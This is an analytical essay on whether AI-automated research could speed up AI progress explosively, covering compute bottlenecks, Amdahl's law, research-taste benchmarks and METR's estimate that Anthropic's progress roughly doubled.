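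Davidson gave several reasons to distrust these numbers. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands. They measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. Most cover short periods, and estimates over longer periods give a higher σ. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms with plenty of one input gradually invent methods that make better use of it. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI could make that adjustment in days or weeks.

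The first point makes the factory estimates less reliable, but σ could be either lower or higher in AI research than in a factory. The point about cleverer workers does favour a higher σ. A quick adjustment is more doubtful, because researchers would have to test which new ways of working succeed, and some of those tests would need the same scarce chips.

Davidson also argued that the ceilings are too low. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, he judged a ceiling below ten times implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he put σ between about 0.83 and 1. Because he derived this range for σ from an intuition about the ceiling, it adds no further evidence about the ceiling.

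Forethought asked five researchers at AI companies about the workforce in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, which supplies 900 times the labour, and they were less optimistic. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports that experiment compute would probably be a bottleneck. With equal weights, the formula gives that workforce a 2-fold speed-up if σ is 0.5 and a 30-fold speed-up if σ is 1. The simulation's range for the initial jump, 2 to 32 times, therefore includes almost all the speed-ups implied by the disputed values of σ below 1.

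Davidson expected the difference between σ = 0.83 and σ = 1 to matter little until late in an explosion. The formula supports this only for modest increases in labour. A thousandfold increase speeds up research tenfold if σ = 0.83 and 32-fold if σ = 1.

### Where the formula starts

Another objection is that the formula's starting point is arbitrary. Imagine a company with all of OpenAI's chips but only one researcher, who works slowly. If that company's labour and compute are each set to 1, with equal weights and σ = 0.71, the formula implies that no number of geniuses could make its research more than six times faster. That can't be right, because OpenAI already does far more than six times as much research as one slow person could.

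The error is in the weights. The weight on compute, α, is the percentage by which research rises at the starting point when compute rises by 1 per cent. The lone researcher can't even use the chips already there, so α should be close to zero. With σ = 0.71, a weight of 0.5 on compute limits research to about six times its present speed, a weight of 0.1 to about 300 times, and a weight of 0.9 to 1.3 times.

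Equal weights on labour and compute are a reasonable guess for today's companies. They pay top researchers enormous salaries, and those researchers ask for more chips, so both inputs must be valuable. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. In July, METR (2026) guessed that making researchers 3.5 times as productive would double the overall pace of research and development, which is almost exactly what Greenblatt's weights imply. But these are still guesses, and with σ = 0.71, Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds on compute would lower the ceiling to less than three times today's speed.

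If σ were well below 1 for raw compute, companies would have gained little from buying chips faster than they hired people, and the share of their budgets spent on chips should have shrunk as chips got cheaper. In Whitfill and Wu's data that share grew, which is why their baseline σ is so high. Sceptics can still argue that companies needed the extra chips just to keep running the same number of large experiments as their models grew. Much of the argument for a strict compute limit therefore depends on whether researchers need to run experiments at close to full size.

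### Learning from small experiments

Davidson argues that experiments may not need full-size models. Researchers can train a series of small models with a change and another series without it, plot the results against compute, and extend both lines to the size they care about. If models a thousandth of the full size predict the result reliably, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test.

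Some changes are easier than others to judge from small experiments. The transformer outperformed the LSTM even in Gundlach and colleagues' tiny training runs, so a researcher with only small models would have picked the right design. The same researcher would have rejected a change that hurts small models and helps only large ones.

Henry Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab found that the algorithmic improvements that add most to large models' capabilities also need the most compute to find and validate, which suggests that a lack of computing power for experiments is a serious problem. But they studied discoveries by people whose supply of chips kept growing. An automated workforce with a fixed supply might find more methods that need little compute to test.

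A company would also have to keep getting better at extrapolation. Whitfill and Wu's alternative model includes a term for how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If that term is constant, it changes neither σ nor the conditions for an explosion. Suppose AI can learn from tests at a thousandth of full size what people could learn only from tests at a hundredth. The company can then run ten times as many tests, but it gets that increase only once. To keep the shortage from returning as labour grows, the tests would have to keep shrinking, to a ten-thousandth of full size, then a hundred-thousandth and so on. At some point they would be too small to show anything useful.

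Davidson's stronger argument is historical. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of near-full-size experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. If algorithmic progress depended on such experiments, it should have slowed, but it doesn't appear to have. This is good evidence against the extreme result that σ is near zero, though it would be better if anyone had measured algorithmic progress accurately. Gundlach and colleagues argue that a few old ideas became more valuable as models grew, which could have hidden a slowdown in the discovery of new ones.

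### Making each experiment cheaper

Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets researchers run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips. Davidson considered this a fundamental problem for the sceptics, who assume that an essential input stays fixed.

He has a point. If every doubling of efficiency doubled both the number of AI researchers and the number of useful experiments, neither would become scarce relative to the other, so research effort would double for any value of σ. An explosion would again require only that *r* exceed 1.

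Speeding up research without more computing power for experiments depends on inference and training becoming more efficient together. Running AI researchers uses inference, while many experiments consist of training, and a technique that reduces the compute needed for one may not help with the other. With σ below 1, whichever improved more slowly would limit the overall pace of research.

Whether research can speed up without more computing power also depends on what the experiments are for. A test that uses 1 per cent of the compute of the largest training run needs the same number of chips however good the algorithms are, so better algorithms don't let a company run more of these tests. A company could avoid this limit for a while by keeping its models at the same level of ability and reducing the compute they need. This would give it an enormous number of AI researchers about as good as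 the ones it started with. To get smarter ones, it would have to train more capable models, and it would then find out which of its improvements still worked at that level.

Companies can speed up research somewhat by wasting less computing time. If a company's experiments used 20 per cent of its chips' theoretical speed, and automated engineers raised this to the 40 per cent that Meta achieved in training Llama 3.1, the company would get twice as much experimental work from the same hardware, though it couldn't repeat that gain many times.

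### Choosing better experiments

A cleverer researcher might need fewer experiments to make the same discovery. Davidson lists several ways to do this, including having better ideas, using better designs and stopping a test as soon as it is clearly failing. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median estimate was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

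Eight guesses are weak evidence for the number, but this reply is the hardest for sceptics to answer. The factory data don't cover it, and neither does Whitfill and Wu's model, which treats every hour of labour as equally good. Chan and colleagues found evidence that AI can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work, which also supports Davidson.

Choosing experiments better can speed up research only so much, though. If one experiment in ten currently finds an improvement, a researcher who could recognise every failure in advance would find at most ten times as many improvements with the same compute. Any further gain would require ideas that bring larger improvements, and how much greater intelligence would help produce such ideas is the hardest part of the dispute to measure.

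Running AI researchers also uses chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a company must take this compute from experiments, so it should run no AI researchers unless their ideas are better than those of the best humans. That goes too far. If a company moved 10 per cent of its experiment compute to AI researchers, an 11 per cent increase in labour would make up for the loss in the Cobb-Douglas case with equal weights on labour and experiment compute. Even mediocre AI researchers could supply that. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expects the leading company to spend 5 to 10 per cent of its compute on running its AIs and 35 per cent on research experiments, so even a forecast of very rapid progress relies heavily on experiments.

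Davidson adds that AI companies need only one successful route to superintelligence, and some routes may need few large experiments. Companies could, for instance, improve the software that lets a model use tools and check its work, or use the model's best output as training data. These methods have already brought large gains, but nobody knows whether they could lead to superintelligence without better underlying models.

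Overall, he estimated a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone would multiply effective training compute by 100,000 in less than a year, despite the shortage of experiments. Ho later put the chance of a similar gain at about 15 per cent, near the lower end of that range. A speed-up of several times seems much easier to defend, since with equal weights and 100 times the labour, any σ from 0.71 to 1 gives four to ten times today's pace.

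### Tests that would settle the matter

No leading AI company has shown what happens when its research labour grows but its stock of chips doesn't. By You's estimate, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure was $433 million in 2023 and has been growing about fourfold a year, so its experiment budgets were probably growing too during the speed-up that METR found there. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but this is weak evidence about a company with a fixed stock of chips. Denain and Wu point out that Chinese companies, which have far fewer chips, can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many of the experiments, so they aren't a clean test either.

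Better records would help answer this question. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much compute they use for experiments in each area of research over time, and how much they use to run AI researchers. They found no public data on the latter. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* began to provide such figures in September 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), AI-driven work took about 12 per cent of the company's research and development compute in one week of July. Several years of such data would let economists replace Whitfill and Wu's assumed one-third with measured figures. Companies could also record, for each improvement they have adopted, the smallest model in which it showed a benefit. If most showed a benefit at a thousandth of full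 size, the case for a strict compute limit would be much weaker.

A controlled experiment would be more direct. A company could give similar research teams the same amount of compute for experiments but different numbers of AI agents, let them work for several months, and then test their improvements in a large model. With equal weights on labour and compute, ten times the labour should make progress 1.8 times as fast if σ is 0.5, 3.2 times if it is 1, and 4.3 times if it is 2.

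One comparison wouldn't be enough, because a result of 1.8 from the team with ten times the labour could mean either that σ is 0.5 or that σ is 1 and labour has a low weight. Testing a team with 100 times the labour would separate the two explanations. Its result would be about 2.0 if σ were 0.5, and about 3.3 if σ were 1 and labour had a low weight. The company should also vary the experiment compute, to see whether the teams with the most agents gain the most from extra chips.

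## Research work that resists automation or takes fixed time

Even with plenty of chips for experiments, AI research would still include work that AI does badly and steps that take the same time whoever does them. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl gave the standard rule for such cases in 1967, in an argument about computers with many processors. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes *S* times faster:

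$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose AI makes 80 per cent of research work 100 times faster and doesn't change the other 20 per cent. A 100-day project then takes 20 days for the unchanged work and 0.8 days for the rest, so it finishes about 4.8 times as fast. If the automated part took no time at all, the project would still take 20 days.

In 2025, some critics described forecasts of a rapid takeoff as a bet against Amdahl's law. The later milestones of *AI 2027* require research to go more than a thousand times as fast as humans could manage alone. Under that law, this is possible only if the work AI can't speed up is less than a thousandth of the total. The critics thought this unlikely, because building a model also involves collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety. One of them imagined 200 such activities, each at least 0.1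 per cent of the work. If AI gave no real help with ten of them, research could go at most 100 times as fast.

Defenders of the scenario replied that the unautomated share keeps shrinking. In the example above, reducing it from 20 per cent to 10 per cent raises the speed-up from 4.8 to 9.2, and reducing it to 1 per cent raises the speed-up to 50. In *AI 2027* the unautomated share reaches zero before the largest speed-ups begin. If AI by then also thinks 30 times as fast as a person, it finishes even the tasks it does no better than a person in a thirtieth of the time.

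The critic with the 200 activities accepted much of this, but still expected full automation to take longer than the scenario allows. Timing seems to be the right focus for the disagreement about tasks. Amdahl's law limits the gain from AI's other skills only until AI has every essential skill, though that could take years. The reply doesn't address time spent waiting, however, because a training run takes just as long when the researcher thinks faster.

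### Two conditions for an explosion

In October 2026, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI worked out how fast the unautomated share has to shrink, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. His model divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. The model holds the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed.

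If AI can do a share α of the tasks and has unlimited compute for them, *L* human researchers limit total research to

$$R_{\max} = \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is zero, the limit is Amdahl's, so automating 80 per cent of tasks makes research at most five times as fast. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit rises to about 62 times, because plentiful output from the automated tasks partly makes up for scarce output from the others.

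Greater efficiency brings research closer to this limit but can't raise it. Greater capability raises the limit, but the same chips then have to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. An intelligence explosion therefore needs both to improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The two conditions are:

$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R} > 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R} > 1$$

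In this formula, *g*<sub>ν</sub> is the yearly growth rate of efficiency, *g*<sub>R</sub> that of research effort and *g*<sub>h</sub> that of METR's time horizon. The share of the horizon's growth that comes from better software is *s*, and *k* describes how research hours divide between short and long tasks. A high *k* means few hours go into very long tasks.

The efficiency condition is similar to the test for returns to research effort, but it uses the cost of running AI instead of training it. Tadepalli combined four published estimates to get efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. These growth rates put *r*<sub>E</sub> at 1.07, just above the threshold, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

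The capability condition is harder to check, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. As a stand-in, Tadepalli used the time people took on 96 of METR's tasks. Under the fitted curve, each time the time horizon doubles, AI automates about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could do before. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and in the model, software accounts for 46 per cent of that growth. The resulting *r*<sub>C</sub> is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

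To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges:

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress explodes | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only span the available evidence. The growth rate of efficiency matters most. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent in the fastest fifth.

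The capability estimate of 3.45 is less secure than it looks. The value of *k* comes from the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and none of them took more than 18.5 hours. If the same curve holds for longer tasks, less than 1 per cent of research hours go into tasks longer than a month of full-time work. That is hard to believe when research projects in the field often last many months, unless those projects split neatly into shorter tasks. Fitting the curve to all tasks longer than one hour gives a lower *k*, which reduces *r*<sub>C</sub> to about 1.4. If tasks also couldn't replace one another at all, *r*<sub>C</sub> would drop to about 0.5 and the condition would fail.

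The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so research could meet both conditions and still stall for lack of experiments. It also assumes that new discoveries improve the AI researchers without a new training run. These omissions make an explosion look too easy, but others make it look too hard. Humans always keep some share of the tasks, so the model can't describe fully automated research. An AI that chose research directions far better than any person would count only as a more efficient worker on that one task.

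### What eight times as much code is worth

When AI speeds up coding but not the rest of a researcher's job, total output rises less than coding output does. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per person per day to the company's software as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated the effect on a researcher's total output. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI hadn't helped with the other half, and that a new line of code was worth as much as an old one. With code and other work weighted equally in the Cobb-Douglas formula, total output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

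This result hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other research work. Kwa's equations give these figures:

| σ between code and other work | Coding speed per hour | Time now spent coding | Researcher's total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

If extra code is of little use without more of everything else, researchers will spend most of their time on the other work, so they would produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster. If code can easily replace other work, they will code nearly all day, and a smaller speed-up would be enough to produce the same output. Both cases assume that researchers divide their time sensibly, which they may not do when a new tool is fun to use.

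The assumption about the value of each line is the weakest. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for comparable tasks when they could use AI, by the central estimate. Correcting for that would lower the estimated productivity gain from 2.8-fold to about 2.1-fold. When code takes less effort to write, people also take on projects they would once have skipped as not worth the effort. Kwa's central estimate was a productivity gain of about 2.5-fold, but others at METR disagreed. One colleague thought the amount of useful code might have increased by closer to 2.5-fold, which would make researchers only 1.6 times as productive by the same formula. Counting AI's help with reading, planning and analysis, which Kwa left out, would raise all these productivity estimates.

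The gain shrinks again for the company as a whole, because research also uses compute. With Greenblatt's weights, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make research and development about 1.8 times as fast if compute doesn't change.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that models can write far more code than a person but don't make anyone 100 times as productive. He attributed this to their worse judgement and their inability to check their own work well enough. New models keep catching up in some of these areas, but Schulman found it hard to predict how many more rounds of improvement would be needed.

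### Research judgement

Researchers often use the word "taste" for the judgement their work requires. It includes deciding which problems are worth solving, which experiments to run and what to conclude from the results. AI may be much better at some of these decisions than at others.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could recognise good proposals for AI safety research. An AI model wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals with confident ratings that differed by at least two points. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference 60 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimated that another human researcher would agree 77 per cent of the time.

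With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so even Fable 5's score is barely distinguishable from chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The scores are too imprecise to rank the models, but they provide no evidence that general progress has improved this kind of judgement.

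The human score of 77 per cent comes from pairs chosen because people felt sure about them. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time. One reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that the test allowed enough resources for a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with experts, not whether the experts were right.

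AI does much better when it can measure the result. In another study, Anthropic had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten faults in AI models, such as deception and flattery. Public benchmarks already measured these faults. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

The best evidence on designing experiments comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested models on eight research problems, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, did the programming. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem was the standard for comparison.

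Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). It typically needed about 17 hours of chip time to reach a result that took the best expert 40. This advantage has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. The quality of the final results, regardless of how long they took, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

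These problems also came with a clear, fast score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of the problems, two models became about half as efficient, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. The models were also worse than experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

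Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for inventions. They classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a major component that was missing from the published literature. Most of the better submissions combined known methods. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for models or humans to produce a new idea, so the test is weak evidence of which would invent something as important as the transformer.

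AI now seems better than experts at running a short, well-defined project but much less reliable at deciding which project to run. People spend far fewer hours choosing a project than running it, but a bad choice can waste months of work. AI also still struggles with less clearly defined work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

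### The length of a training run

Chan and colleagues estimate that large training runs take three months or more. If each generation of AI has to finish such a run before it can help with research, a company can produce at most four successive generations a year. That would rule out the fastest takeoffs in Bostrom's classification, which last minutes to days.

A three-month training run doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last. If automated researchers work at ten times today's pace, they make two and a half years of progress during one run, and the next model can use all of it. Over four consecutive runs, they would make a decade of progress in a year. The run only delays the point at which better AI speeds up research, because the AI doing the research doesn't improve until its successor is ready.

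Companies can also choose shorter runs. Suppose a company with a fixed stock of chips wants the best possible model by a certain date, using the algorithms it knows when the run starts. A longer run uses more compute but older algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency grows at a continuous rate *g*, a run of length *T* gives effective compute proportional to

$$T e^{-gT}$$

The best run length, *T*, is 1/*g*, where *g* is the exponential growth rate of efficiency. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume, that is about six and a half months. If research goes ten times as fast, it is about 20 days. Preparing each run and fixing its problems would make the real cycle longer, but the calculation suggests that the three-month length is partly a choice, and that companies would shorten it if their methods improved much faster.

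Some improvements don't need a new large training run. A company can give an existing model more reinforcement learning or better tools. It can also overlap its training runs. If it started one every month on a third of its chips, it would get a new model every month, but each would still take three months to train and would get only a third of the compute of a three-month run on all the chips.

A company could go further and keep training a model while people use it. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that this problem was still unsolved but that he was confident the industry would solve it. He thought the main difficulty was releasing and controlling such a model, because constant changes leave no time for the usual safety training. Continual training also wouldn't help with every improvement. Replacing the transformer with a different design, for example, would probably mean training a new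 model from scratch.

Experiments also take time, and Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a larger cluster doesn't add rounds of learning. If a discovery needs 20 experiments in sequence and each takes two weeks, a million AI researchers still have to wait 40 weeks unless they can skip some experiments or make them smaller.

Steps that take a fixed time matter more when a forecast requires a larger speed-up. At ten times today's pace, a year of progress has to fit into about five weeks, which leaves room for a 20-day training run and many short experiments. At a thousand times today's pace, it has to fit into less than nine hours. Researchers would then have to avoid any step that takes a day or more, or get far more progress from each step than they do now.

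## What has been measured inside AI companies

A company can ask its researchers how much AI helps them, time their work with and without it, or check whether its models are improving faster than before. The results have differed widely, and most of the records needed to explain why are private.

### Timing developers with and without AI

The best-known experiment tested tools that are now far out of date. Between February and June 2025, METR (2025) studied 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one, and the developers recorded how long the work took. Because the assignment was random, a difference in average times would reflect the tools and not the difficulty of the tasks.

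The developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, so they overestimated their speed with AI by about half.

In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) found that the returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI (with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new ones 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include no effect, and METR doesn't trust these results much. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and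 one finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some participants ran several agents at once, so they couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its results suggest, because the people and tasks that AI helps most were the most likely to be missing from the data. This problem gets worse as AI improves, since fewer people will agree to work without it. METR's alternatives include running shorter experiments with higher pay and giving everyone the same fixed tasks.

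Surveys are easier to run, but the 2025 trial is a good reason to distrust them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and judged that the survey gave little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk of catastrophe from the model was very low. But it objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

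### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then looked for such a speed-up directly. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people examined Anthropic's research. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that METR is funded by donations.

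*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models. The team did see their benchmark scores, and it dated each model from the day most employees could use it. The choice of date matters because a model can help with research for months before the public hears of it, and some models are never released.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

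| Analysis | Recent pace, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At a pace of 1.9, one year would bring almost as much progress as two years did before. The interval around this estimate is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. Changing the assumed spread of difficulty alone moved the estimate to either 1.1 or 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

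METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case comparing them on the same benchmarks could hide some of its progress. Most of the team settled on a doubling for tasks with clear specifications, based partly on nonpublic evidence.

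METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the overall pace has doubled, this implies that without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. The guess is very uncertain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's share and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

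People still directed the research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that it might soon. For now, much of the benefit seems to come from implementing ideas faster. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas.

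METR foresaw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year, but readers can't tell which limits it examined or how close any of them were, because Anthropic redacted that analysis (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Anthropic also removed estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that the company wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check.

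METR disclosed other problems with the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic before or during the work and declined it, so a colleague reviewed that person's contribution. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Anyone who accepts the doubling is mostly trusting METR's judgement, though none of these problems makes the estimate wrong.

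### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company reaches it if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI's automation of research is a plausible cause.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below a factor of two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in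 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it might soon meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had done so. Its stated reasons were the overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than observations of current ones. The announcement is therefore mostly a forecast by people with good information and doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement.

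### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up of researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra estimated how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra starts from the two parts of effective compute, training compute and algorithmic efficiency. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so algorithms must have supplied all of the extra progress. Let *f* be the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms, measured in doublings of effective compute. To double overall progress, algorithms have to improve faster by a factor of

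$$1 + \frac{1}{f}$$

If algorithms used to supply half of the progress, they must now be improving three times as fast. If they supplied two-thirds, the figure is 2.5 times. Cotra widens this to two to three times, because METR's doubling is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it. This calculation assumes that AECI scores rise by about the same amount with each doubling of effective compute, however the doubling comes about.

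Next, Cotra assumes that research effort depends equally on labour and experiment compute, in the Cobb-Douglas form, and that twice the effort gives twice the pace. With experiment compute on its old path, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, so two to three times the pace takes four to nine times the labour. Other assumptions about how well labour replaces compute give very different answers:

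| How labour and compute combine | Labour for twice the pace | Labour for three times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 2, equal weights | 3.3 times | 6.1 times |
| σ = 1, equal weights (Cotra's assumption) | 4 times | 9 times |
| σ = 1, two-thirds weight on compute | 8 times | 27 times |
| σ = 0.71, equal weights | 5.3 times | 23 times |
| σ = 0.5, equal weights | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

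Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months, researchers need about a tenfold speed-up to maintain it.

That guess may be too low for Cotra's own assumptions. Suppose algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year and the returns to research effort, *r*, equal 1. After six months at double the normal pace, efficiency is 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been, and each further improvement takes 1.7 times the effort. To keep up that pace, the company then needs about 3.5 times the usual effort, or 12 times the labour. At triple the normal pace, it needs 81 times the labour. An 81-fold speed-up is hard to believe when people still direct the important work. So if METR's doubling is right, either the speed-up in algorithms is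 near the bottom of Cotra's range, *r* is well above 1, or something besides extra labour is making discoveries easier.

Cotra describes a tenfold speed-up as a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. This helps more than giving each researcher nine extra colleagues, because people in larger teams get in one another's way.

Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure. In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra finds the agreement striking, but it is weaker evidence because neither number is very reliable. METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered without much thought, and the developers in the 2025 trial had been wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. An error as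 large as theirs would reduce the speedup from 12 times to about 8, but nobody knows whether people make larger errors when a tool does more of the work.

Earlier in the year the estimates were much lower. Based on the amount of code researchers wrote, METR's Thomas Kwa estimated a gain in their output of about 2.5-fold for the second quarter. Better models could have quadrupled that by October, though this would be a very fast rise. Alternatively, progress might have sped up by less than METR's central estimate. If the 1.4 figure is right, algorithms are improving 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as before. The second step of Cotra's calculation would then require only 2.6 to 3.2 times the labour, without allowing for harder problems.

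Under Cotra's "naive extrapolation", superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration keeps compounding. A single doubling doesn't show that it will, because compounding requires each round of the feedback loop to be stronger than the last. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) examines what METR's findings imply for each link in the loop.

Davidson revised his view most on the link from better models to more labour, which he now thinks is much stronger than he had believed. He concludes that METR's findings rule out strict limits on how much labour can help without more compute, since labour accelerated and compute did not. The last row of the table shows that with equal weights and a σ of 0.5, Anthropic could not have got such a speed-up from labour at all. But the shortage of compute could still stop progress from accelerating at higher speeds. Davidson also thinks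 that some of the gain came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, which would have sped things up without any extra labour.

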